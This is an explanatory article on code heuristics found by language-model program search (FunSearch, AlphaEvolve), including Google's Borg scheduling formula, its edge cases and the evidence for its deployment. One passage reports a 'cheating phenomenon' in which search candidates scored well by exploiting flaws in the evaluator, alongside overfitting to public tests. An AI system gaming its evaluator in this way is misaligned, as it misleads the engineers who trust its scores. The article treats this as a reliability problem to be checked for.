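# AI-discovered heuristics in production infrastructure: how they are classified and reviewed

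## How language models search for programs

An AI-discovered heuristic is a rule, written as ordinary computer code, found by an automated search in which a language model proposed the candidates. A heuristic gives good answers quickly without guaranteeing the best one. Large computing systems depend on many of them, for instance to decide which machine should take a job or how to split a big calculation into pieces that suit a chip. Engineers have mostly written these rules by hand. Since 2023, two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, have found some that beat the hand-written ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that one of these heuristics now helps schedule jobs across Google's data centres.

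### Heuristics and bin packing

Online bin packing is the usual small example. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next appears, and stay there. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. If the bins are machines and the items are jobs, this is a simplified version of what a data-centre scheduler does.

Two simple heuristics dominate in practice. First fit puts the item in the first bin that has room for it. Best fit puts it in the bin with the least free space that can still hold it. Both open a new bin when nothing fits. Suppose each bin holds 10 units and five items arrive with sizes 5, 7, 3, 4 and 1:

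| Item | First fit | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | bin 1 (5 left) | bin 1 (5 left) |
| 7 | bin 2 (3 left) | bin 2 (3 left) |
| 3 | bin 1 (2 left) | bin 2 (0 left) |
| 4 | bin 3 (6 left) | bin 1 (1 left) |
| 1 | bin 1 (1 left) | bin 1 (0 left) |

The two heuristics place the third item differently. First fit puts it in bin 1, which leaves too little room there for the 4, and ends up using three bins. Best fit fills both bins exactly. The sizes 4, 7, 2, 4 and 3 reverse the result. Best fit puts the 2 into a gap of 3, leaving a space of 1 that no later item fits, and needs a third bin, while first fit uses two.

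So neither rule is better on every list, and the better choice depends on which items tend to arrive. An improved rule is hard to invent but easy to score, since a computer can run any proposed rule on a long list of items and count the bins. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* introduced FunSearch, a method that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues built for problems with this asymmetry.

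They also wrote every rule in the same form, as a short function that scores each bin with enough room. The item goes to the bin with the highest score. Best fit then takes one line of code, which sets the score to minus the space that would remain in the bin. FunSearch began its search from that line.

### The search loop

Automated program search is older than language models. In genetic programming, software changes the programs in a pool, keeps the ones that perform well and changes those again. Programmers had to write the mutation rules by hand, and Novikov and colleagues point out that such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a given field. A language model can replace these rules because it was trained on a lot of human code and its edits tend to be sensible.

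A person sets up the search by supplying a complete starting program, which can be crude, and marking the part that may change. They also write an evaluator, the code that scores each candidate. For bin packing, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote the code that hands out the items and finds the bins with room, and left only the scoring function open to change. They acknowledge that a fixed skeleton limits what the search can discover, but found that it improved results overall because the model did not have to rewrite code that already worked. In AlphaEvolve, a pair of comments marks the block that may change. A tutorial from Google Cloud, which now sells access to the system, explains that everything outside the block stays fixed, including the evaluator, so the model cannot raise a candidate's score by changing how it is scored.

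The system then assembles a prompt from earlier candidates, favouring those with high scores. A FunSearch prompt normally holds two earlier functions, sorted from worse to better and numbered as successive versions. It ends with the header of the next version, and the model writes the body. AlphaEvolve's prompts are longer and can include scores, program outputs, written advice and research papers.

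The model answers with code. AlphaEvolve usually prompts the model for an edit, which gives a passage to find in the current program and its replacement, then applies the edit to produce a new candidate. The evaluator runs the candidate and returns one or more numbers. FunSearch discards any program that crashes, runs too long or gives an invalid answer. In the Google Cloud tutorial, where the exercise is to fit circles into a square, a candidate with overlapping circles scores minus infinity, and the evaluator attaches a note on what went wrong for use in later prompts.

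Candidates that survive go into a database, which the system uses to build the next prompt, and the cycle repeats. FunSearch divides its database into "islands" that develop separately, because keeping only the current best program would soon leave the search stuck on variations of one idea. From time to time, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a frozen language model, meaning one that does not change during the search, so the progress accumulated in the database.

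One rule found by such a search gives each bin 1,000 points and subtracts the bin's free space multiplied by the space that would remain after packing. For the bin with the least free space, it then multiplies the score by the size of the item and subtracts the fourth power of the leftover space. Suppose an item of size 40 could go into a bin with 42 units free or one with 100. The first bin scores 36,624 and the second −5,000, so the item goes into the first, as it would under best fit. If the first bin had 60 units free instead, it would score −168,000 and the item would go into the second. The rule takes the tightest bin only when the fit is very close, which avoids leaving small gaps like the one that made best fit use a third bin in the example above. It beat both standard heuristics on benchmark problems. The search supplied only the code, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues worked out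 this explanation by reading it and watching it pack.

Some gains do not depend on a new idea. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four openly available evolutionary coding agents and classified each edit. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical constants. They also took 15 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only the constants, using a standard optimisation method with 24 trials per program. In 13 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best score of the whole run. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

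### The evaluator and held-out data

This kind of search favors candidates that score well, even if they do so because of a mistake in the evaluator. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which some candidates scored well by exploiting gaps in the evaluator. In one case, the evaluator checked only selected points for a condition that was supposed to hold everywhere. AlphaEvolve freezes the scoring code, which prevents candidates from altering it but does not correct flaws it already contains.

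Even a sound evaluator can give a misleading score if a program overfits the evaluator's test cases. Testing the program afterwards on held-out data, which the search did not use, checks whether it generalises. Romera-Paredes and colleagues developed one packing rule on generated lists as long as those in the smallest of four benchmark sets. They then tested it on all four sets, and its lead over best fit grew on the longer lists.

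A rising score during the search is weak evidence by itself that a program will do well on held-out data. Pelleriti and colleagues showed this when they took programs that four systems had written for programming-contest problems and scored them again on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points in the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. These were contest puzzles and short runs of 100 steps, so the rates may not carry over to industrial use. Held-out data is also limited, since it can only represent conditions that somebody thought to collect.

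For some problems a stronger check exists. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) combined teams of AI agents with mathematical proof. According to CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs*, the agents' proposals went through Lean, a program that checks proofs, because researchers cannot yet run such large quantum circuits to test them. Proof can show that an algorithm computes the right thing, but whether a packing rule will suit next month's jobs is an empirical question that has to be tested with the evaluator and held-out data.

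### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues name three ways in which AlphaEvolve (2025) goes beyond FunSearch (2023). FunSearch could change only a single Python function, in practice 10 to 20 lines of it, whereas AlphaEvolve can work across whole codebases in many programming languages. FunSearch pursued one objective, and AlphaEvolve can pursue several. That helps even an engineer who cares about only one number, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied material to build on. Finally, FunSearch relied on fairly small models trained solely on code, while AlphaEvolve uses frontier models and gives them context and feedback in plain language. ("Solely" is a little strong: FunSearch's main model, Codey, was a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code.)

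The change of model reduced the number of samples needed. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its model for its published results and needed an evaluator that finished within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so each candidate can be tested for hours on many machines at once. Longer tests matter for infrastructure, where a fair test may require simulating a data centre or timing code on a real chip.

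In both systems, the model only performs a set step in a loop that people designed. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which an AI agent runs the search and a separate verifier scores the results. The final output can still be a plain piece of code.

### Model, search system and discovered program

"The AI" can refer to three different things: the language model, the search system or the discovered program. The language model is a large trained neural network, such as Google's Gemini, that turns a prompt into text. The search system, FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, is the software that runs the loop and calls the model. The discovered program is the finished code that people use. For the commercial version of AlphaEvolve, Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the models, the program database and the component that builds prompts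 as parts of the service, and the evaluator as the customer's responsibility. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, describe the last step as the customer deploying the resulting algorithm in its own systems.

Anyone who wants to examine a discovered program needs its code, because running the same prompt again is unlikely to reproduce it. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The resulting programs nearly always ran and typically achieved about three quarters of the original score, but they almost never matched the original program.

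The code can also run without the language model. When an item arrives, the packing rule described above does a few multiplications and subtractions for each bin and picks the bin with the largest result. The rule contains no learned network and stays the same until somebody edits it. The computationally intensive work of generating and testing candidates is finished before the first real item arrives.

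A neural network trained to do the same job would take part in every decision. For each item, it would pass the state of the bins through layers of learned weights to produce a choice. With its weights fixed, it could be just as repeatable as the packing rule. However, Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that neural networks typically need specialised hardware and are notoriously hard to verify against a specification. For Google's scheduler, Novikov and colleagues give similar reasons for preferring code to deep reinforcement learning, which trains such networks by trial and error.

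Some discovered programs, however, use machine learning. The retailer Coolblue, one of the customers whom Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote, used AlphaEvolve to improve a demand forecast, and the result combined several regression models fitted to data. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve write programs that call language models. One therefore has to inspect a discovered program to know whether it uses machine learning.

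When the program is a fixed rule, it may be unclear whether the law counts it as AI, which affects the legal duties that apply. The rule is a few lines that a programmer could have typed, and any legal definition of AI has to exclude ordinary software. But a large AI model helped make the rule, and a definition may consider how software was made as well as what it does. The rule would need review even if there were no AI laws. An engineer who writes a scheduling rule by hand can usually give a reason for each term. The search kept its terms because they raised a score, so the case for trusting the rule has to come from the evaluator, the held-out data and whatever people can work out by reading the code. The amount of review needed does not follow from the rule's legal status, since a poorly tested rule could waste a great deal of computing capacity even if no AI statute covers it, and a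 covered rule might be simple enough to check in an afternoon.

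## The scheduling rule in Google's data centres

### Borg and stranded resources

Google's Borg system decides which machines run which programs. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) is the fullest public account of it, though some details have probably changed since. At the time, Borg ran hundreds of thousands of jobs, from the services behind Gmail and web search to batch calculations that lasted seconds or days. It managed machines in groups called cells, and the median cell had about 10,000 machines.

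Every job comes with a request for CPU (processor cores), memory and other resources. Users can request CPU in thousandths of a core and memory in bytes, and Verma and colleagues found few obvious correlations between the two amounts. A machine can therefore run out of one resource while it has plenty of another. For example, if a machine has 16 CPUs and 64 GB of memory, four jobs that each need 2 CPUs and 16 GB will fill its memory and leave 8 CPUs idle. Those CPUs are called stranded resources, because no other job can use them until a running job finishes and frees some memory.

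Novikov and colleagues framed this problem as vector bin packing with two variables. Each machine is a bin with a CPU capacity and a memory capacity, and each job has a CPU size and a memory size, both of which must fit. Ordinary bin packing cannot represent this, because each item has only one size. The two-variable version is a simplification, since Borg also tracks disk space and network ports. Jobs leave as well as arrive, and *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026) includes departures in its model of a similar problem.

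Engineers had written heuristics for multi-resource packing long before AlphaEvolve. *Multi-resource Packing for Cluster Schedulers* introduced Tetris, a scheduler that considers CPU, memory, disk and network together. By 2015, Borg already had a scoring method designed to reduce stranded resources.

### The formula

AlphaEvolve started from the heuristic that Borg was using in production and evolved a replacement. The new function takes four numbers: the CPU and memory that a job needs, and the CPU and memory free on a machine. Let *a* be the CPU required divided by the CPU free, and *b* the memory required divided by the memory free. The function published by Novikov and colleagues is then:

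score = −(a + b + a/b + b/a)

The machine with the highest score, meaning the one closest to zero, ranks first.

The terms a/b and b/a measure the mismatch between the job's ratio of CPU to memory and the machine's ratio of free CPU to free memory. Because (a − b)² is never negative, a² + b² is at least 2ab, and dividing by ab gives a/b + b/a ≥ 2. The sum equals 2 only when a = b, which happens when the two ratios are the same. A job that needs 4 GB per CPU reaches this minimum on a machine of any size with 4 GB free per free CPU. The sum rises to 2.5 if one share is twice the other, and to 10.1 if it is ten times the other.

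The remaining part, a + b, is small when the job would use only a little of what is free, so it raises the score of emptier machines. It cannot exceed 2 if the job fits into the free capacity, but the mismatch terms have no upper limit, so how closely the two shares match usually affects the score more than how much capacity is free. If one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, the machine scores below −4, which is worse than any perfectly matched machine, including one that the job would fill completely.

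Novikov and colleagues describe the function as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, but it contains no constants fitted to Google's machines. Swapping CPU and memory leaves the score unchanged. Any tailoring came from the selection process, in which AlphaEvolve scored candidates in a simulator of Google's data centres.

### A worked example

Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB, and four machines have room for it:

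| Free on the machine | a | b | a + b | a/b + b/a | Score | Left after placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 CPUs, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | −2.2 | 36 CPUs, 144 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | −3.0 | 4 CPUs, 16 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 | −4.0 | nothing |
| 40 CPUs, 20 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.125 | about −9.0 | 36 CPUs, 4 GB |

Best fit would choose the machine with 4 CPUs and 16 GB free, because the job fills it exactly. The discovered rule ranks that machine third. For the three machines whose free capacity matches the job, the rule's ranking is the reverse of best fit's.

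With two resources, the order of the other machines under best fit depends on how one measures leftover space. If only memory counts, the machine with 40 CPUs and 20 GB comes second, because the job would leave just 4 GB there. The discovered rule puts it last. With 36 CPUs and 4 GB left, the machine could take only jobs that need very little memory, and most of its CPUs might be stranded.

Extra free capacity can lower a machine's score. A machine with 5 CPUs and 20 GB free would score −3.6 for this job, well above the machine with 40 CPUs and the same 20 GB free. The larger machine already has too much free CPU for its free memory, and this job would make the imbalance worse. However, the mismatch terms don't measure how much worse. For a job one hundredth the size with the same proportions, they would still total 8.125 on that machine, even though the job would hardly change its free capacity.

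The rule's preference for emptier machines favours one side of an old trade-off between spreading jobs out and packing them tightly. Verma and colleagues wrote that Borg's original scoring method spread jobs across all the machines, which its engineers sometimes called "worst fit". This left room for sudden increases in load but fragmented the free capacity, making large tasks harder to place. Best fit, which packed machines tightly, kept some empty for large tasks but left little margin when users or Borg misjudged how much a task would need. It was particularly bad for batch jobs that requested very little CPU and were set up to use whatever was idle.

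Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* explains that operators also need empty machines for system updates and for large virtual machines (software-defined computers that share a physical server). A rule that sends jobs to the emptiest well-matched machine would tend to leave fewer machines empty, unless Borg's other criteria compensate. Novikov and colleagues do not say why a formula with this preference did better in their simulator. One possible explanation is that a machine with more room left in both resources can accept a wider range of later jobs.

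### Correctness by construction

Borg places a job in two steps. It first finds the machines that meet the job's constraints, such as a particular type of processor, and have enough available resources. It then scores those machines and picks one. Borg uses the discovered function only for scoring, so the function cannot send a job to a machine that Borg has ruled out. Novikov and colleagues therefore call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction".

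This safeguard guarantees that the chosen machine can run the job, but not that it is a good choice. If somebody changed the −1.0 at the front of the published expression to 1.0, the machine with 40 CPUs and 20 GB would rank first in the example above, and Borg would keep choosing the worst-matched machine it could find. Every placement would still be "correct" in this sense, but stranded resources would pile up across the fleet. Large jobs might also have to wait because no single machine had enough of both resources.

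Even a feasible placement can disrupt other work. As Verma and colleagues described Borg, it counted resources as "available" if they were held by lower-priority tasks that it could evict. If the chosen machine did not have enough unused capacity, Borg killed such tasks, starting with the lowest priority, and put them back in the queue. For less important jobs, the feasibility check also relied on estimates of what the tasks already on a machine would use. When those estimates were too low, the machine could run out of resources, and Borg killed or slowed some of the tasks. The ranking can therefore affect whose work Borg interrupts, even when every placement meets the stated requirements.

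Other parts of Borg limit this influence. In 2015, the score also depended on how many tasks a placement would evict, whether the machine already had the necessary software, and whether a job's tasks were spread across separate power supplies. Novikov and colleagues likewise mention "other objectives" alongside the new function, without listing them or giving their weights. In a large cell, Borg examined machines in random order only until it had found enough feasible ones, then chose the best of those, so it could miss the machine that would have scored highest in the whole cell.

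### Names and edge cases in the published code

The published function is only seven lines long, including a blank one, but two of its variable names are misleading. `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual` hold the share of the free capacity that the job would use, although "residual" normally means what remains. The names therefore reverse the apparent purpose of the first two terms. The rule prefers the machine with 40 CPUs and 160 GB free to the one with 8 CPUs and 32 GB free. If the variables held the share left over, a smaller a + b would mean a tighter fit, and the machine with less free capacity would win. A reviewer who relied on the names alone would think that the rule packed machines tightly.

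The function can also divide by zero. If a job requests no CPU, *a* is 0 and b/a is undefined, and a job that requests no memory causes the same problem in a/b. With ordinary Python numbers, the published function would stop with an error. Verma and colleagues wrote that all of Borg's components were in C++, where the same floating-point division normally gives infinity. Every machine would then score minus infinity, so the scores could not be used to choose between them. Google has not published how the production code handles these requests. Borg may require a minimum request, or engineers may have added a check when they moved the function into production. The guarantee about feasible machines does not cover this case because it applies only if the function returns a usable score.

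Very small requests are valid and can produce extreme scores. A job that requests a thousandth of a core and 4 GB of memory scores about −1,000 on a machine with 8 CPUs and 32 GB free. On a machine with twice as much free memory, it scores about −500. The difference makes some sense, because a job that needs almost nothing but memory belongs on a machine with plenty of it free. But if Borg simply added this score to its other criteria, a gap of 500 could outweigh them. Such jobs may be fairly common. In 2015, a fifth of the tasks outside the high-priority "production" class requested less than a tenth of a core. Google has not said whether Borg rescales or caps the score.

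The published code also leaves the meaning of "free" unclear. If it covers only unused capacity, a job that needs evictions can have a share above 1, and a machine with no unused CPU causes another division by zero. If it includes capacity that Borg could reclaim from lower-priority tasks, neither problem arises for a feasible machine, but a machine full of such tasks would look empty.

Novikov and colleagues published the function to illustrate a result, and the code around it may handle every case, so none of this shows that the production scheduler has a bug. But nobody outside Google can fully check the deployed rule by reading those seven lines.

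### The 0.7% figure

After tests in the simulator and on held-out data, Google rolled the function out to its entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that it continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's compute resources, which would otherwise be stranded, and that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results. The function had been in production for over a year when they announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. In a cell of 10,000 machines, a 0.7% gain would add the capacity of about 70 machines that Google would not have to buy or power.

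Google made all of these measurements itself, and there are few similar deployments to compare them with. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) surveys several systems that score candidate programs in simulators or similar test setups, and AlphaEvolve is the only one with a reported production deployment.

Outsiders cannot tell how strong the baseline for this figure was, because Google has not published the heuristic that the new rule replaced. "Compute resources" could mean CPU, memory or some combination. Novikov and colleagues also do not explain how they estimated what would have been stranded under the old rule once the whole fleet had switched. They might have kept some cells on the old rule for a while, replayed the same jobs under both rules, or compared the fleet before and after the rollout. These methods have different weaknesses. For example, a change in the mix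 of jobs could distort a simple before-and-after comparison.

They also give no variance, so an average of 0.7% could mean a similar gain in every cell, or large gains in some and losses in others. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) found losses behind an average gain. They had a language model write rules for admitting requests to a batch of limited size on a graphics processor, using real request data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. When the search rewarded average improvement over first come, first served, the rules improved the average by about 30% but did worse than first come, first served on 7.5% of the request streams. The losses were mostly on short streams, where the rules turned away low-value requests to save room for higher-value ones that never arrived.

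Karimi and colleagues then changed how the search scored rules. They ran the new rule and the old one on the same streams, took the differences in cost, and averaged the worst 5% of them. If that average shows an improvement, the overall average must too. Rules found this way improved the average by only 12.3%, but did worse than first come, first served on fewer than 0.01% of streams. These results do not show that Google's rule makes any cell worse, since admitting requests is a different problem. The same calculation across Google's cells would show whether it does, and would need only data from running both rules on the same workloads.

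Outsiders cannot replicate the result either, because they lack the old heuristic, the simulator and the snapshots that Google used. They can run the published formula on other workloads, including a month of Borg data from May 2011 that Google released, but the results would be weak evidence about the 0.7%.

Google's later publications have not filled these gaps. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeats the figure without new details. Novikov and colleagues' May 2026 review of AlphaEvolve's first year lists several infrastructure gains but omits the scheduling rule, as does Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's general-release announcement in July. InfoQ (2026) noted that all the performance figures in that announcement came from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. The omissions could reflect a preference for newer results, but they leave it unclear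 whether the rule is still in use and whether its gain has lasted as Google's workloads have changed.

The 0.7% is plausible as a further improvement to a system that engineers had tuned for years. Verma and colleagues reported that Borg's scoring method in 2015, a hybrid of spreading and tight packing, gave about 3–5% better packing efficiency than best fit. The two figures are not directly comparable because they use different baselines and measures. Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes defined the earlier measure in *Evaluating job packing in warehouse-scale computing*, where they argue that common measures such as queueing delay miss important behaviour in clusters like Google's. If AlphaEvolve started from the hybrid or a descendant of it, the 0.7% came on top of the earlier gain, but Google has not said whether it did.

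Decisions about how to organise the cells had larger effects. Verma and colleagues estimated that running high-priority and low-priority work on separate machines would require 20–30% more machines in the median cell. To measure this, they removed machines from a simulated cell until its workload no longer fitted. They used 15 cells, repeated each experiment 11 times with different random choices, and showed the full range of results. The 0.7% figure would be much easier to judge with a similar account of its method and the range of results.

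### The choice of code over deep reinforcement learning

Google also considered training a neural network for the job with deep reinforcement learning. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They consider these qualities essential in a system that so much else depends on.

The published formula supports the claims about interpretation and debugging fairly well. If Borg puts a job on a surprising machine, an engineer can work out the four terms for each candidate and see which term decided the ranking. A network's score would not come with such a breakdown. Verma and colleagues described a simulator that could reload a saved state of a cell and let engineers step through Borg's decisions, and a formula like this suits that kind of investigation. Anyone who reads the code can also find the division by zero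 without running a test, whereas engineers would probably have to discover a network's bad inputs by trying them.

A reader can tell from the formula why one machine outranked another, but not why thousands of such choices leave fewer resources stranded across a fleet.

The claim that the function is easy to deploy is also believable. It needs only a few arithmetic operations per machine, which matters because some cells were already receiving more than 10,000 tasks a minute in 2015. The claim that it performs better than the reinforcement-learning approach is harder to assess, because Novikov and colleagues give no results for that approach and do not describe the network or how much effort went into training it. The function could easily outperform a weak or hastily trained network.

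Google does use machine learning in some placement decisions. Google Research describes using learned models to predict how long each virtual machine will run, because a rough estimate of when they will end helps a scheduler pack them better. The Borg formula doesn't take time into account, so it would give the same score to a job that finishes in ten seconds and one that runs for a month.

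## Which discovered programs have been deployed

Google and its customers have reported many discovered programs besides the Borg rule. Their announcements use words like "improved", "optimised" and "integrated", which could describe a good test result or a program that a live service depends on. Five stages help to separate these cases:

- Found: a search has produced the program, and it scores well on the evaluator.
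- Benchmarked: somebody has compared it with an established alternative on held-out data or in another realistic test.
- Merged: engineers have added it to the code or chip design behind a live system.
- Running live: real users or workloads depend on it.
- Measured live: somebody has measured its effect on the live system.

A program can stop at any stage. Engineers might merge it but never switch it on, or run it for years before anyone measures what it contributes. The Borg rule reached the last stage, because Google reported fleet-wide measurements after the rollout. This section lists each program at the furthest stage that a public source supports, so some have probably gone further.

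### FunSearch's bin-packing rules

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch on two families of online bin-packing problems. The first comes from the OR-Library, a standard collection. Its item sizes are whole numbers between 20 and 100, all equally likely, and each bin holds 150. In the second, item sizes follow a single-peaked Weibull distribution with an average of about 40, and each bin holds 100. The researchers chose this family because it resembles many real scheduling problems. FunSearch produced a separate rule for each family. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) report in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* that the search scored candidates on 20 generated lists of 120 items for the first family and on five lists of 5,000 items for the second.

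Romera-Paredes and colleagues then measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum for a packer who can see the whole list in advance:

| Data set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (shortest lists) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 (longest lists) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
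| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

An online rule generally cannot reach this minimum, but the Weibull rule came very close on the longest lists. For 100,000 items averaging about 40 in size, the minimum is roughly 40,000 bins. Best fit would use about 1,500 extra bins, and the Weibull rule about 12.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues repeated the Weibull search ten times. All ten resulting rules beat both standard heuristics on lists of 10,000 items, with an average excess of 0.44%.

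The OR-Library rule is a list of thresholds. It puts an item in an open bin if no more than 7 units would remain. Otherwise, it opens a new bin rather than leave a gap of 8 to 21 units. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and the only open bin has 75 units free. Best fit would use that bin and leave 15. The discovered rule scores the open bin 0.97 and an empty bin 0.99, so it opens the empty one. No item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 could never be filled, whereas a later item might fill the 75 units almost exactly.

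This approach needs a long list of items, because the rule keeps bins open until an item fits them well. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit did better on average for lists of fewer than about 90 items.

The Weibull rule is much harder to understand. Its last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list, so a bin's rank depends partly on the order of the list. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out the rule's behaviour from the code alone, so they compared its choices, item by item, with those of worst fit, which uses the emptiest open bin. Roughly, the rule uses a bin that the item fills exactly if there is one. If not, it behaves like worst fit as long as more than about 20 units would remain in the bin, a threshold that does not appear in the code. Otherwise, it opens a new bin.

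Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. It uses the tightest bin if no more than *a* units would remain, avoids leaving gaps between *a* and *b*, and otherwise falls back on a standard heuristic such as first fit. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, it beat best fit by an average of 2.71% on the OR-Library distribution, and FunSearch's rule by 0.71%. A version based on worst fit beat FunSearch's Weibull rule by 0.12%. All their experiments, including the search for good values of *a* and *b*, ran in a few minutes on a laptop. They acknowledge that it may have helped to know from the start that something better than best fit existed, which FunSearch had to discover.

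### How far the packing rules generalise

The rules' lead over best fit mostly disappears when the item sizes change. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran ten heuristics on 6,064 lists from 12 data sets. Three of the heuristics came from FunSearch, two from Evolution of Heuristics, a similar search system, and five from human designers. Best fit had the lowest average excess, and FunSearch's OR-Library rule came second. The short FunSearch rule that gives each bin 1,000 points, described earlier, won outright on one data set but finished in the lower half overall.

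The Weibull rule came last on every data set, even one drawn from a Weibull distribution with different parameters. On average, it used 113% more bins than the minimum, compared with about 6% more for best fit. Anyone who had deployed it because of the 0.03% figure would have needed to watch closely for changes in the workload.

Sim and colleagues also retuned the constants in the discovered rules. This changed the rules' results across the whole collection by at most 2.5%, sometimes for the worse. They suggest that tuning cannot fix such specialised rules. But they tuned each rule on lists like those from its original search, so their test doesn't show what tuning for a new data set would achieve. Herrmann and Pallez chose new values of *a* and *b* for every distribution they tried, and their simple rule then beat all the others.

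No FunSearch bin-packing rule is known to have run in production, so these rules remain at the benchmarked stage. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used simulated data and were optimistic about industrial use but reported none. Neither re-test mentions live use. Herrmann and Pallez also looked for research that built on the rules themselves and found none, although 744 papers had cited FunSearch by October 2025. A company could be using a rule privately, but it would probably have had to change it first, because the published rules handle only one resource and assume that items never leave. The OR-Library rule also depends on there being no small items, whereas many Borg tasks request only a small fraction of a core.

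In *Re-evaluating LLM-based Heuristic Search*, Quan, Sun and López-Ibáñez (2025) tried a harder packing problem, asking a language model to write a complete program for packing boxes into containers in three dimensions. The model could not reliably produce valid programs until the researchers supplied tested code for checking overlaps and stability, and let it repair its own errors. The resulting heuristic was about as good as a simple human-designed one. It rivalled established solvers only after the researchers put its scoring function inside a more sophisticated human-written program, and it fell further behind as the constraints became tighter.

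Although the model could change the whole packing strategy, nearly all of its improvements were to the scoring function. Quan and colleagues suspect that current models are better at this kind of change. Scoring functions are also easy to add to an existing system, as Google did with Borg, so the programs that these searches find most easily may also be among the easiest to deploy.

### The tiling rule in Gemini's training

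After the Borg rule, the clearest deployment is a rule that Google uses when it trains its Gemini models. Much of the work in training is multiplying large matrices, or grids of numbers. These do not fit in a chip's fastest memory all at once, so a kernel (a small program written for the chip) divides the calculation into blocks called tiles. If the tiles are too small, the chip wastes time moving data, and if they are too large, they do not fit in that memory. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the design of the chip and the memory that neighbouring steps need.

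Engineers previously chose tile sizes with either an automatic tuner or a hand-written rule. The tuner could try many sizes, but it had to start again whenever the matrix shapes changed, which interrupted research. A rule could give a size for any shape immediately, but a good one took experts months to develop. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule. They collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave half to the search and held back the other half for testing. The evaluator timed each candidate on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

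The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the discovered rule than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues state that the rule "has been deployed in production".

That puts the tiling rule at the running-live stage, and possibly further. The paper does not say whether the 1% was measured on a full training run or calculated from the kernel's speed-up. It also describes the rule without printing its code, so outsiders cannot check whether it is as simple as the Borg formula. "Production" also has a narrower meaning here, because the rule helps Google build a model and is not used to answer users' questions. A badly chosen tile size would slow training but would not change the result of the multiplication.

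The tiling rule is separate from AlphaEvolve's better-known method for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Novikov and colleagues present the method as a mathematical discovery and do not report any use of it in Google's systems.

### FlashAttention and the TPU circuits

Two other results from 2025 were rewrites of existing code and added no new decision rule. FlashAttention is a widely used way of computing attention, the step in which a language model relates each part of a text to other parts. Google's compiler translates it into lower-level code, and Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit that code directly. This made the kernel 32% faster and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs 15% faster.

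The test was realistic because it used the configuration of a model that serves users at scale on graphics processors. However, Novikov and colleagues do not say that the faster code ever served anyone, and they mention adding such improvements to compilers only as a possibility, so the code counts as benchmarked. To deploy the edits, which were made to the compiler's output, engineers would have to reapply them each time they compiled the model or build them into the compiler.

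The TPU edit got further, reaching the merged stage. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the chip's matrix-multiplication unit by rewriting part of the circuit in Verilog, the standard language for describing hardware. Google integrated the new version into the design of an upcoming TPU. The edit may have made no difference to the finished chip, because synthesis tools, which turn Verilog into a detailed circuit, found the same improvement independently. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's advantage was finding it earlier in the design process. They give no figure for the area or power saved.

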